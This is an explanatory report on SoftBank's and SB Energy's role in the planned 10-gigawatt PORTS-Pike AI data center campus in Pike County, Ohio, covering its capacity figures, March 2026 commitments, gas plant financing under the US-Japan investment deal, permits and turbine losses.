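# SoftBank's Role in the 10-Gigawatt PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio

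## What is planned in Pike County, and who is taking part?

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is a planned complex of AI data centers near Piketon, a village in Pike County in southern Ohio. SB Energy, an American subsidiary of the Japanese holding company SoftBank Group, would build it on and beside the Portsmouth site, where the US government enriched uranium for nearly half a century. The campus would need about 10 gigawatts of electricity, most of it from new gas-fired power plants. It could have up to seventeen data center buildings, according to terms that Pike County (2026) released for public comment in November. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has agreed to lease the entire campus for 20 years and expects construction to continue until 2032. On 19 November 2026, SB Energy still listed the campus as not under construction.

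### The Portsmouth site

The site takes its name from the city of Portsmouth, about 22 miles to the south. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, picked Pike County for a large enrichment plant to work alongside those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Paducah in Kentucky. The Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Background* attributes the choice to the area's plentiful water and labor, reliable electricity and good transport.

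Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, while bombs and most reactors need a higher share of the lighter uranium-235. The Portsmouth plant raised that share by gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed, against porous barriers, and molecules containing uranium-235 passed through very slightly more often. Each pass barely raised the share of uranium-235, so the plant repeated the step in about 4,000 stages. The compressors used about 18 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and demand peaked at about 2,100 megawatts.

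According to the Department of Energy, the plant ran from 1954 to 2001 and occupied about 1,200 acres of a 3,777-acre federal property. It first enriched uranium for the weapons program and the navy's submarines. From the 1960s it increasingly produced fuel for commercial reactors, and after 1991 it produced only that. In 1993 the government leased the production buildings to the United States Enrichment Corporation, now Centrus Energy, which stopped enrichment in May 2001 and returned the plant in 2011 for decontamination and demolition.

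The power lines date from the same years. In October 1952 a group of utilities formed Ohio Valley Electric Corporation to supply the plant, and the company still has its offices in Piketon. Its two generating stations, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, opened in 1955 with a combined capacity of about 2.4 gigawatts. They are connected by 705 circuit miles of 345-kilovolt line, the first system of that voltage in the United States, according to the company's *Pre-Qualification and Filing Package* (2024). Its largest shareholder is American Electric Power (AEP), the parent of AEP Ohio, which owns 39 percent directly and another 4 percent through a subsidiary.

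When the government's power contract ended in April 2003, all of the two stations' output became available to the utilities behind the company. The Portsmouth site still sits in the middle of the strong network that grew up around its former customer, the enrichment plant, but that network only partly suits the campus. In 2009, when the Department of Energy retired a 345-kilovolt station on the site, the company rerouted the lines that had fed it around the old station. The campus would also draw nearly five times as much power as the enrichment plant did at its peak. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely over AEP's existing equipment. The remaining capacity depends on new power plants and new lines.

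The land appeals to developers because it has been an industrial site since the 1950s, has a working water system, and has a single owner, the federal government, that wants it back in use. In 2025 the Department of Energy put the plant on a list of 16 federal sites where it could invite developers to build data centers, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). SB Energy is leasing federal land there, which speeds up development according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026), and the first phase is to cover 189 acres.

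Much of the property is unavailable, however. A cleanup that began in 1989 continues, with more than 2,200 people working on the site. The Department of Energy reports that crews are still deactivating one of the three huge process buildings and have nearly finished with another. A 300-acre waste disposal facility, a set of centrifuge buildings and a plant that converts leftover uranium hexafluoride occupy other parts. The campus would therefore also cover adjacent private land, about 2,700 acres by SB Energy's count.

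### How the project's capacity is counted

The size of the campus is given as both 10 gigawatts and 8 gigawatts, and both figures are correct. A gigawatt is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts, and measures the rate at which a power plant can deliver electricity or a customer can draw it. A data center needs power for its computers and for the equipment that cools them, and some electricity is lost as heat in wires and transformers before it reaches a chip. Developers therefore often give only the power available to the computers, in gigawatts of IT capacity (GW-IT).

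In a joint release with NVIDIA on 17 August, SB Energy (2026) described plans for at least 10 gigawatts of new generation in Ohio, yielding 8 gigawatts for computers (8 GW-IT). The ratio is 1.25, so each watt for the computers requires another quarter of a watt for cooling and losses. Data center engineers use a similar ratio, power usage effectiveness, to measure how efficiently a finished building runs. The 1.25 is cruder because it compares planned generating capacity with planned computer capacity rather than measured power use.

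The ratio is still useful for comparing announcements. NVIDIA's support covers an initial 4.25 GW-IT, which would need about 5.3 gigawatts of supply, and the remaining 3.75 GW-IT would need about 4.7 gigawatts. Spread evenly over seventeen buildings, 8 GW-IT comes to about 470 megawatts of computers in each. OpenAI did not specify whether its "first 800 megawatts" refers to grid supply or computer capacity. If it means supply, it would run about 640 megawatts of computers. If it means computer capacity, the campus would have to draw one gigawatt in 2028.

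The campus therefore did not shrink between March, when officials announced a 10-gigawatt data center, and August, when OpenAI leased 8 GW-IT. SB Energy's project list makes the campus look larger than it is relative to the company's data center in Milam County, Texas. The list gives total capacity as 10 gigawatts for Ohio and about 750 megawatts for Milam, but the Ohio figure is total power, while the Milam figure matches the 753 megawatts of IT capacity that the company reports elsewhere.

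### Who does what

SoftBank Group, led by its founder Masayoshi Son, is an investment company with holdings across the technology industry. In this report, "SoftBank" means this parent company, not its Japanese telecom subsidiary, SoftBank Corp. SoftBank controls SB Energy and was itself a partner when the project was announced in March. SB Energy, the developer, intends to build, own and operate the data center. It does not expect to own the gas plants, which another SoftBank affiliate is developing.

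Two federal departments take part. The Department of Energy controls the Portsmouth site, pays for most of its cleanup and leases part of it to SB Energy. The Department of Commerce is involved through the US-Japan investment agreement, the 2025 trade deal in which Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in US projects in return for lower tariffs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) reports $33.3 billion in Japanese funding under that agreement toward 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation for the campus.

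The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), which lends to projects abroad on behalf of the Japanese government, is one of the public institutions Japan chose to finance investments under the trade deal. The Department of Energy named no lender in its March announcement, so at that point JBIC's role in the Ohio project was implied by the deal's general design.

AEP Ohio, the local utility, serves nearly 1.5 million customers and would connect the campus to the grid. Its *Piketon Area Improvements Project*, announced in April, would add substations and several new lines, including two at 765 kilovolts, more than twice the voltage of the lines from the 1950s. SB Energy has committed to paying for the substations and new lines.

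OpenAI and NVIDIA publicly joined the project in August. OpenAI is the tenant and will use the computers to train new models and run its products. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, will be the only supplier of computing hardware on the campus. It is also providing credit support, a promise to cover certain payments if OpenAI cannot make them, and has agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy. OpenAI already held a stake in SB Energy, as did SoftBank, which controls it. Because of these ties, none of the three companies is an impartial judge of the campus's merits.

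### SB Energy before Ohio

SB Energy, the partner responsible for getting the data center built, began in 2019 as a developer of solar farms and battery storage. In a profile on the website of SEIA, the American solar industry's trade association, the company reported that it had brought 1.3 gigawatts of solar power into service in California and Texas in less than three years. By June 2026 it was operating about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and batteries in those two states. One of its solar farms, a 900-megawatt project in Texas, supplies a Google data center. SiliconANGLE reports that the company is also building two storage facilities in California, one of them with a 580-megawatt solar array.

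SB Energy turned to data centers in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a firm that designs, builds and runs them. The purchase gave it engineers with data center experience, and it had customers within a year, but the buildings take longer to finish. On 1 September 2026, SB Energy filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Latitude Media (2026) called the change of strategy dramatic and quoted this sentence from the filing: "No data center capacity is currently in operation." SB Energy had no gas plant in operation either.

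Passages of the S-1 in Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026) confirm that two of its data centers were under construction by then. Both are in Texas. The smaller, Cosmos, is on a former 3M site in Austin. It has 50 megawatts of IT capacity, and its customer is a SoftBank affiliate. OpenAI is to use the larger one, in Milam County. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*, an investor profile that reproduces the company's own description, puts the company's whole data center portfolio at 8.8 GW of IT capacity. Ohio accounts for 8.0 GW of that, or about nine-tenths. The campus would be more than ten times the size of the largest data center SB Energy has started, which is still unfinished.

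SB Energy described its experience more generously in its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, a mid-2026 request for federal help in coordinating permits. It claimed a proven record of developing, building and operating data centers and power plants at gigawatt scale. It cited 13 projects, finished or under construction, with 5.8 gigawatts of power infrastructure, and more than $17 billion raised from banks and other lenders. That is a substantial record in energy, but it does not show that the company can operate a data center. Some of the experience carries over, since a data center developer also has to find land, secure grid connections and borrow on a large scale.

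Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), which summarizes the amended S-1, gives SB Energy's revenue as $213.5 million for 2025 and $177.1 million for the first nine months of 2026. Substantially all of the 2026 revenue came from the company's older power business, and the company expected its first data center rent late in the year. It also has a backlog of $439 billion, its estimate of future revenue under signed contracts. Nearly all of the backlog depends on data centers that SB Energy has yet to complete, and the company warned in the S-1 that it could not guarantee finishing them on time or at all.

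### Names and dates

Officials introduced the project in March as the PORTS Technology Campus, using a common short form for the Portsmouth site, and the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) still used that name on 16 June. By 17 August, SB Energy, NVIDIA and OpenAI were calling the same project the "PORTS-Pike Technology Campus." They gave no reason in their announcements. The site is in Pike County, while the city of Portsmouth is in the next county south. Both names were still in use in November, when Pike County's terms had the old name in the heading and the new one in the text.

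Its main public steps in 2026 were these:

- February: SB Energy presented plans for a 9.2-gigawatt gas-fired power plant, as Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026) later recalled.
- 20 March: the Departments of Energy and Commerce, SoftBank and AEP Ohio announced their partnership in Piketon and held a ceremonial groundbreaking.
- 17 August: OpenAI announced its 20-year lease, and NVIDIA its credit support and its investment in SB Energy.
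- 1 September: SB Energy filed its S-1, with a plan to list its shares on Nasdaq.
- 19 November: SB Energy amended the S-1, adding its results for the first nine months of the year.

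## What did SoftBank undertake in the March 2026 partnership?

SoftBank was a partner in the announcement of 20 March 2026 but promised very little in its own name. Its subsidiary SB Energy made nearly all of the specific commitments, and some of those were only plans. At the ceremony, SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, spoke of a $500 billion campus, but that figure does not appear in the Department of Energy's release or fact sheet. There is firm evidence of only one signed contract, a lease of federal land to an SB Energy affiliate, and the lease begins with site studies.

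A parent company is not ordinarily responsible for its subsidiary's debts or promises unless it has guaranteed them, and none of the March announcements mentions such a guarantee. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) of the same day names SoftBank alongside SB Energy in one undertaking, the plan to build new power plants. AEP Ohio (2026) listed the Department of Energy, SB Energy and itself as the parties in its own announcement and did not mention SoftBank.

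### Plans and commitments

The Department of Energy wrote in its release that SB Energy "is planning to build" 10 gigawatts of new generation. Because this was only a plan, SB Energy could have delayed, scaled back or dropped it without breaking a promise. The amount was also imprecise. The fact sheet lists "at least" 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, while CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* gives the total as "up to" 10 gigawatts. The department did not name a source for the remaining 0.8 gigawatts.

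Four days later, the Department of Energy wrote on its blog that SB Energy had "committed to build" the 10 gigawatts, which would be a much stronger undertaking than the one in the release and fact sheet. But the department cited no new agreement, so the weaker wording is safer to rely on.

The release describes SB Energy as "investing" $4.2 billion with AEP Ohio in power lines, which implies that spending had begun. AEP Ohio called the investments "planned", to go ahead "when approved", and reported that it had only begun to work out routes. The state's siting board had not yet permitted any of the new lines. AEP Ohio wrote that SB Energy "is committed to paying" for them, but it called the arrangement a "framework" and left the method of recovering the cost to later regulatory filings.

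Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank's 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure* treats the choice of 765-kilovolt lines as a sign that the demand is real, because utilities do not plan such lines for speculative customers. The choice is some evidence of AEP Ohio's confidence, but planning routes costs far less than building lines, and the campus had no announced customer in March.

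According to the release, SB Energy also "has committed" to make excess generation and transmission capacity available to the grid. Enforcing that commitment would require an agreement on how much capacity counted as excess, when SB Energy had to offer it and at what price, but the department published no such terms. SB Energy would probably want to sell the excess power anyway, because the owner of a grid-connected power plant normally wants to sell whatever its main customer does not use. The campus would draw 10 gigawatts, as much as the generation planned for it, so there would be much to spare only while the campus was unfinished or running below its peak.

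The fact sheet adds several commitments that are not in the release. SB Energy committed to a $40 million community benefits agreement and to paying for faster cleanup of the Portsmouth site, though the department wrote only "helping fund" in its blog post. The fact sheet also states that SB Energy and AEP "will agree" to a special electricity rate for the campus, which implies that they had not yet done so.

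The parties released no signed contracts with these announcements, though some probably existed. According to the fact sheet, the project had already "secured" equipment with long delivery times, including high-voltage electrical gear. Insurance Journal's *SoftBank’s Son Says Ohio Data Center to Be $500 Billion Project* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, reports that SB Energy's co-chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, said the gas turbines had been sourced and the first would arrive within a year. "Secured" and "sourced" could each describe a binding order or a reservation that the buyer can cancel. Neither account gives a price or names a supplier.

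### The land lease

The Department of Energy had been preparing the lease since at least 17 November 2025, when its notice *Lease of Real Property (Batch 1 Property) at Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2025) proposed leasing 189 acres under federal rules for putting defense nuclear sites to economic use. By the time of the ceremony, the department wrote that it "is leasing" land to an SB Energy affiliate.

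The Department of Energy does not appear to have published the lease, but some of the terms are in its *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026), an environmental review form signed on 29 April. The tenant is Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, and the lease runs in phases. In the first phase, the tenant must establish whether the campus is feasible and what permits, design and construction it would need. The lease also requires a substantially complete environmental assessment of the land. Other parts of the lease may require the tenant to build, but the department did not describe such a requirement.

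### What was new in March

The gas plants were the oldest part of the March announcement. The Trump administration had presented them on 17 February as a 9.2-gigawatt, $33 billion project near the city of Portsmouth, with SB Energy as operator. The project was the largest of the first three under the US-Japan investment agreement. The other two, an oil export terminal in Texas and a synthetic diamond plant in Georgia, brought the total to $36 billion. SupplyChainBrain reported that Japan's trade ministry listed SoftBank itself as the company involved in Ohio.

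At that point, neither the government nor SB Energy had disclosed the plant's layout, permits, financing or how it would connect to the grid, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. PJM, the grid operator, told the magazine it had not known of the project before the announcement. Two days later, local officials in Pike and Scioto counties reportedly still had no information about where the plant would go.

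In March 2026, the partners specified a location and a use for the power. They added a data center, a lease of federal land, AEP Ohio's power lines, and SB Energy's promises on cleanup and community money. They also raised the planned generation from 9.2 to 10 gigawatts.

Japan's contribution did not rise in March, since the Department of Energy acknowledged in its release that the $33.3 billion in Japanese funding was part of the earlier announcement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that month's meeting between President Trump and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also separates the $36 billion announced in February from a second group of Japanese investments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the states with new projects as Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Texas, not Ohio. Adding the February and March figures therefore counts the Ohio gas plants twice.

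### What Son and the officials said at the ceremony

Son and three members of Trump's cabinet attended the ceremony in Piketon. Son compared the campus with Stargate, the $500 billion data center venture he had announced with OpenAI and Oracle 14 months earlier. "Instead of many locations, many years," he said, "now we are delivering $500 billion in one campus."

The figure comes from Son alone, and SoftBank did not undertake to spend it. Jiji Press' *SoftBank's Son Unveils AI Data Center Project in Ohio* reported that he meant the initial investment "including external funds", so it includes money from other investors, lenders or customers. Son also spoke of $1.5 trillion over 20 years. Neither press account divides these totals among buildings, computers and power supply, or gives SoftBank's share.

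The first phase was to be an 800-megawatt data center, and the reported figures for it differed widely. An SB Energy official said the company would invest $10 billion, according to WYSO's *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio* (2026). According to the Bloomberg article, the company expected the phase to cost $30 billion to $40 billion.

The most likely explanation for the gap between the two first-phase estimates is the cost of the computers. SB Energy told Bloomberg that its future customers would be involved in sourcing the chips and other equipment. The $10 billion could therefore be SB Energy's own spending on buildings and electrical systems, and the higher figure the cost of a data center full of chips. Neither article confirms this, but it is consistent with Son's figure of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The higher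 estimate for the first phase comes to between $37.5 billion and $50 billion per gigawatt, and the lower one to only $12.5 billion. Son's total therefore looks like an estimate for a fully equipped campus, much of which SB Energy might never pay for.

SB Energy planned a further 800 megawatts but gave no details. So 9.2 of the 10 gigawatts, everything beyond the first phase, had no separate cost or completion date.

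Son and the Department of Energy both expected construction to start by the end of 2026, but estimates of when it would finish varied. WYSO reported that Tim Walsh, the assistant secretary for the department's cleanup program, expected the data center to be online in two years. Exchange Monitor's *Webcast available of Ports Technology Campus ceremony* reported that he expected the whole project to be complete in that time. Only the first phase could plausibly have been finished in two years. SB Energy aimed to complete that phase in early 2028, but the department expected construction jobs to last four years, and Hossfeld expected the last turbines to start up only by the end of the decade.

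Data Center Frontier reported that early filings for the first phase's grid connection had a 2028 target, but AEP Ohio expected power to begin flowing to the site in 2029.

A week after the ceremony, Ohio senator Bernie Moreno contrasted the project with Intel's delayed chip factories elsewhere in Ohio. "It's fully funded, SoftBank has committed the money," he told Donaldson (2026), in *Sen. Moreno*. Nothing the partners published in March supports that claim. Son had included outside money in his total, the Department of Energy attributed the funding for the gas plants to Japan, and SB Energy had not yet announced a customer whose rent could repay lenders.

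### The Portsmouth Consortium

The day after the ceremony, SoftBank and 20 other companies launched the Portsmouth Consortium, a group of 12 Japanese and 9 American businesses interested in working on the project's gas plants and AI infrastructure. According to SoftBank Group's *Launch of the “Portsmouth Consortium”* (2026), the consortium aims to take part in construction and "maximize business opportunities".

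Seven of the companies are banks: Mizuho, MUFG and Sumitomo Mitsui from Japan, and Citi, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley from the United States. Most of the others sell things that a power plant or data center needs. GE Vernova makes gas turbines, Carrier makes cooling systems and Fujikura makes optical fiber. Bechtel and Kiewit are construction firms, and Kinder Morgan runs gas pipelines.

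Much of this group had come together before the Ohio project had a site. Power Magazine's February article includes a list of companies that the two governments had put forward for possible deals under the investment agreement, and 13 of the 21 members are on it, including SoftBank. The other eight are the seven banks and Sumitomo Electric. For many of the companies, the list gives a maximum value of possible business, such as $25 billion each for Bechtel, Kiewit and SoftBank. These amounts cover the whole agreement and are not pledges to Ohio.

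All 21 companies "expressed their intention to participate". SoftBank's announcement contains no amounts, prices, delivery dates or division of work, so there is little anyone could enforce. A bank in the consortium would still have to study the borrower, approve a loan and sign for it, and could decline at any stage. A manufacturer would still have to agree on a price and a delivery date. Members may have signed something among themselves, such as a confidentiality agreement, but SoftBank did not publish one.

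The expression of intent still gave SoftBank a public list of likely lenders and suppliers less than five weeks after the gas project first became known, and a company that had agreed to be named might be embarrassed to withdraw. The consortium's announcement records only that Bechtel and Kiewit were interested, although ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that they "have been tapped for the project", which sounds like the award of a contract.

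SoftBank serves as the consortium's secretariat, or administrative office. This is the clearest job the parent company took on in its own name in March, and it requires organization more than capital. It also puts SoftBank on both sides of future negotiations, because it coordinates the potential suppliers and lenders and is the parent of SB Energy, which would buy and borrow from them.

### The March undertakings

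The table sets out each undertaking as it stood in March. The details of the land lease come from the April form.

| Item | Party | Wording in March | Known contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW of new generation, including 9.2 GW from gas | SoftBank and SB Energy | "plan to build" | None published |
| $33.3 billion for the gas plants | Japan | "Japanese funding", first announced in February | No loan agreement published |
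| 10 GW data center | SB Energy | "planned" | Land lease only; no customer announced |
| 189 acres of federal land | Department of Energy and an SB Energy affiliate | "is leasing" | Lease signed; text apparently unpublished |
| $4.2 billion of power lines | SB Energy to pay, AEP Ohio to build | "is committed to paying" | None published; AEP Ohio refers to a "framework" |
| Excess capacity for the grid | SB Energy | "has committed" | None published |
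| Special electricity rate | SB Energy and AEP | "will agree" | Not yet agreed |
| Faster cleanup of the site | SB Energy | "committed to paying"; later "helping fund" | None published |
| $40 million for local communities | SB Energy | "has committed" | Community benefits agreement named; text not published |
| $500 billion campus | Son, speaking at the ceremony | "we are delivering" | None; the total includes outside money |
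| Work on or loans to the project | 21 consortium members | "expressed their intention to participate" | None published |
| Running the consortium's office | SoftBank | "Secretariat" | None published |

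## Who pays for, builds and owns the gas power plants?

Under the current plan, Japan pays for the gas plants, and the US Department of Commerce and a JBIC entity own them through a joint vehicle. A SoftBank affiliate develops and operates them but has no ownership stake. As of 19 November 2026, little of this appeared to be under contract. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SB Energy's amended S-1 of that date, which describes the plants as "not yet financed or constructed". SoftBank had meanwhile spent billions of dollars on power equipment, and it wrote off part of that in November.

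### How the US-Japan investment agreement pays for a project

The two governments set out the procedure in a memorandum of understanding on 4 September 2025. A committee chaired by the US commerce secretary consults a second committee, with members from both countries, and recommends projects to the president, who chooses among them. Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the money. It can refuse, but the president can respond by raising tariffs on Japanese goods. Because the memorandum is not legally binding, the US relies largely on this threat to get Japan to provide the money.

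The American side also sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the investment. Japan raises its money mainly through JBIC, which can lend or buy shares, and through Nippon Export and Investment Insurance, a state-owned company that insures commercial banks' loans. Ryosei Akazawa, Japan's chief negotiator, said in July 2025 that he expected shares to make up only 1 or 2 percent of the $550 billion. The $33.3 billion that officials say Japan is investing in Ohio is therefore probably mostly loans, which the plants' income would have to repay.

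Once a project earns money, the United States and Japan split the cash left after costs. Each takes half until the payments reach a set amount meant to return Japan's investment. After that, the United States takes 90 percent and Japan 10 percent.

This split affects the price the plants must charge for power. If Japan receives half of the cash, the plants have to pay out $66.6 billion before Japan recovers its $33.3 billion, even without interest. Over 20 years, the length of OpenAI's lease, that is about $3.3 billion a year. Plants of 9.2 gigawatts running continuously would generate about 80.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so each megawatt-hour would have to bring in about $41 on top of fuel and running costs. That figure would change if Japan's loans had their own repayment schedule ahead of the split, but the American half of the early cash would still come out of the same electricity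 sales that repay Japan.

The only step that has clearly taken place in Ohio is the project's selection. According to Bloomberg's *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US's Largest* (2026), the Department of Commerce expected in its February fact sheet that Japan would pay for the project and SB Energy would lead it. SB Energy's amended S-1 is more specific about ownership, which it assigns to a joint vehicle of the Department of Commerce and a JBIC entity, but less definite about money. It describes the plants as "expected to be funded" under the partnership, from commitments "subject to political and budgetary processes". The governments have assigned $33.3 billion to the project, but there is no sign yet that Japan has paid any of it.

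SB Energy had used stronger language a few months earlier, in *Portsmouth Data Center*, its mid-2026 request for help with federal permits. There it wrote that the gas component "was awarded funding" by the Department of Commerce. That is defensible if "awarded" means that the president had picked the project, but most readers would think a grant or loan was in place.

### From builder to neighbor

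SB Energy's role in the gas plants shrank during 2026. In February, the plan was for SB Energy to lead and operate the project, and in March the Department of Energy (2026) named it as a builder of the plants. The mid-2026 permit request still described the data center buildings and gas plants as parts of one project on private land beside the Portsmouth site.

By September, SB Energy was describing a smaller role for itself. "We do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities," it wrote in its S-1, as quoted by Latitude Media. It said "an affiliate of SoftBank that is not our subsidiary" was developing the plants, and that their developer and owner would be responsible for permits and approvals. SB Energy also wrote that it was investing in the early development of large gas plants for its data centers, but Latitude Media noted that it did not connect this spending to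 Ohio.

The separation protects SB Energy's future shareholders from the cost of building the plants, but a delay would still affect them because the campus needs the power whoever owns the turbines. It also weakens two of the March promises. The Department of Energy had presented the project as an example of a technology developer bringing its own power, but the power supply now depends on a different company and two governments. SB Energy had also committed to offer excess generation to the grid. Because it neither owns nor operates the plants, it would need the joint vehicle or its operator to agree.

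SB Energy went further in its amended S-1, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, saying it had signed no agreement, binding or not, with any government body about who would fund, build, own or run the plants. That statement covers only SB Energy. The other SoftBank affiliate, which is developing the plants, could have signed something with the Department of Commerce or JBIC, though neither SoftBank nor the department appears to have announced such an agreement.

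In September, SB Energy described the plants as "not yet financed, constructed or contracted", but its November amendment dropped "contracted". Cape Fear Advisors compared the two versions, and Latitude Media's account of the September filing supports the comparison by listing the same three conditions. A contract may have been signed in the intervening 11 weeks. It could be for construction, equipment or the sale of the plants' power, since energy companies often call a plant "contracted" when its output has a buyer. The lawyers could also have found the old wording inaccurate. SB Energy kept its statement that it had no agreement with any government, so the deletion is not evidence that Japan's money has arrived.

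### SoftBank's fee

SoftBank was to earn a fee for building and operating the Ohio plants, whereas a power plant's developer usually makes its money by owning part of the plant or selling it. In March the Financial Times reported that this fee had been cut by more than 90 percent, according to Yahoo Finance's *SoftBank Project Fee Slashed By Over 90%*. The report linked the cut to officials in Tokyo and growing concern about the $550 billion plan. It also described the ownership much as the later S-1 did, with Japan providing all the finance and the two countries owning the plants through a joint vehicle.

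The dollar value of the cut depends on the original fee. If the fee had been 3 percent of the project's cost, a hypothetical figure used only to show scale, SoftBank would have earned about $1 billion, and a 90 percent cut would have left it with about $100 million. Both amounts are small compared with what SoftBank has put into power equipment.

Japan had good reason to push the fee down. A developer that earns a fee but owns no shares loses little if construction runs over budget, and may gain if the fee is a percentage of the cost. The American side gets half of the early cash without contributing a matching amount. Japan's lenders therefore have the strongest interest in a low price.

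SoftBank still has reason to want the plants despite the lower fee. It controls SB Energy, whose largest project cannot reach full size without them, and it owns part of OpenAI, the tenant. SoftBank may therefore be willing to develop the plants for a very small fee, or even at a loss, if that is necessary to get the campus running.

The amended S-1 is more reliable than outside accounts on who will finance and own the plants, because SB Energy faces legal liability for what it tells investors. Outside accounts still confuse these roles. Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) describes the whole project as financed by SoftBank, while Latitude Media expects the US government to own the plants.

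### The plants before Ohio's siting board

The permit cases now point to at least three gas plants, although early reports treated the project as one. Counted as a single plant, the project would be the largest power plant in the country, according to BloombergNEF data in Bloomberg's *Trump-Backed Gas Plant Could Become Biggest US Power Polluter* (2026). By late March, The Energy Mag's *SoftBank, DOE Back 10GW Ohio AI Data Center and Power Buildout* (2026) expected gas generation in several places.

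A developer needs a certificate from the Ohio Power Siting Board to build a large power plant in Ohio. The board considers the plant's environmental effects, whether it fits the regional grid and whether it serves the public interest. A certificate allows construction but does not require it, and does not prove that the developer has the money.

The applicant in Pike County is Portsmouth Gas DevCo, LLC. Its name and location suggest that it is the SoftBank affiliate in the S-1, or belongs to it, but SB Energy does not explain the connection in its filing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, which read the dockets in mid-November, the company had two cases before the board:

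- A plant of 1.77 gigawatts was the furthest along. The board's staff had to report on it by 5 December 2026, with hearings on 10 December and 6 January.
- A plant of 5 gigawatts was still at the pre-application stage on 16 November.

A third plant, of about 3.5 gigawatts, appeared only in a filing with PJM. Less than a fifth of the planned 9.2 gigawatts had reached a hearing date.

WKKJ's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026) confirmed that the December hearing is for the public and starts at 5 p.m. in the Piketon High School auditorium. Ohio usually holds a local hearing where residents speak, then a second one where the formal parties present evidence and question witnesses. The board votes afterwards, so it could not decide on even the smallest plant before January.

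The board has been receptive to gas plants for data centers. On 19 November it approved plants in Fairfield and Pickaway counties, each to serve a data center next door, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). The Fairfield plant is to have 1,350 megawatts of generation and a 1,040-megawatt battery on 122 acres. The approvals are a good sign for the 1.77-gigawatt plant, which is only about a third larger than the Fairfield plant, but they are a weaker guide to the 5-gigawatt plant, which is nearly four times Fairfield's size.

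The Fairfield and Pickaway plants will have no connection to the public grid, while the Piketon plants are to supply the campus through it. Grid-connected plants must also show PJM that the network can carry their power, and new plants can wait years for that study. In October PJM filed a signed study agreement for the project with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power and gas. Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026) called this an "express lane." The agreement covers only a study, and the power lines involved have separate permits and payment terms.

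### Why the plants add up to more than 9.2 gigawatts

The three plants total about 10.3 gigawatts, compared with 9.2 gigawatts in the S-1. SB Energy did not explain the difference, but both figures could be correct for several ordinary reasons.

Gas turbines produce less power in hot weather because the air is thinner. A fleet rated at 10.3 gigawatts on a cool day might deliver around 9.2 on a very hot one. The developer may also want spare turbines to keep the computers running during repairs. The third plant may instead cover the 0.8 gigawatts of other generation that officials announced in March without naming a source, which would bring the total to 10. Developers also often request more capacity in early filings than they build.

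If Japan's $33.3 billion pays for only 9.2 gigawatts, building 10.3 gigawatts would take about $3.9 billion more at the same cost per kilowatt, and nobody has publicly offered that money. There is no funding gap if 10.3 gigawatts is another way to measure the same turbines.

### The gas pipeline

In its March fact sheet, the Department of Energy referred to a new interstate gas pipeline as part of the development but gave no route, owner or cost. Cape Fear Advisors found no application on file for the pipeline as of 12 November. An interstate pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before construction can start, and getting one commonly takes a year or more.

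The amount of gas the pipeline must carry depends on the type of plant. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from its gas turbines to make steam and drive a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel than a simple-cycle plant, which lets the heat escape. At full output, 9.2 gigawatts of efficient combined-cycle units would burn about 1.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, compared with around 2 billion for simple-cycle units. The higher amount is roughly 2 percent of U.S. gas consumption.

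An emissions estimate suggests that the plant will use simple-cycle turbines, the less efficient kind, at least at first. Oil & Gas Watch, a project of the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, reports that the initial phase alone could release more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If all of that came from the 1.77-gigawatt plant running nonstop, the plant would emit nearly 0.6 tons per megawatt-hour, compared with around 0.4 for a modern combined-cycle plant. The estimate may include other equipment on the campus, so this inference is uncertain. Simple-cycle turbines would still make sense for a developer in a hurry, because they are quicker to build and a steam turbine can be added later.

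### Turbines and SoftBank's $3.7 billion charge

Gas turbine manufacturers have sold much of their production years ahead, so buyers pay advances to hold a place in the queue. By early 2026 SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of turbine capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*.

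On 10 November SoftBank reported a loss of ¥597.2 billion, or about $3.73 billion, on these purchases. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026), citing the company's financial report, attributes about $2.85 billion of the loss to advances that SoftBank could not get back and $880 million to contract changes and settlements. The charge was equal to more than three-quarters of SoftBank's net loss for the six months to 30 September.

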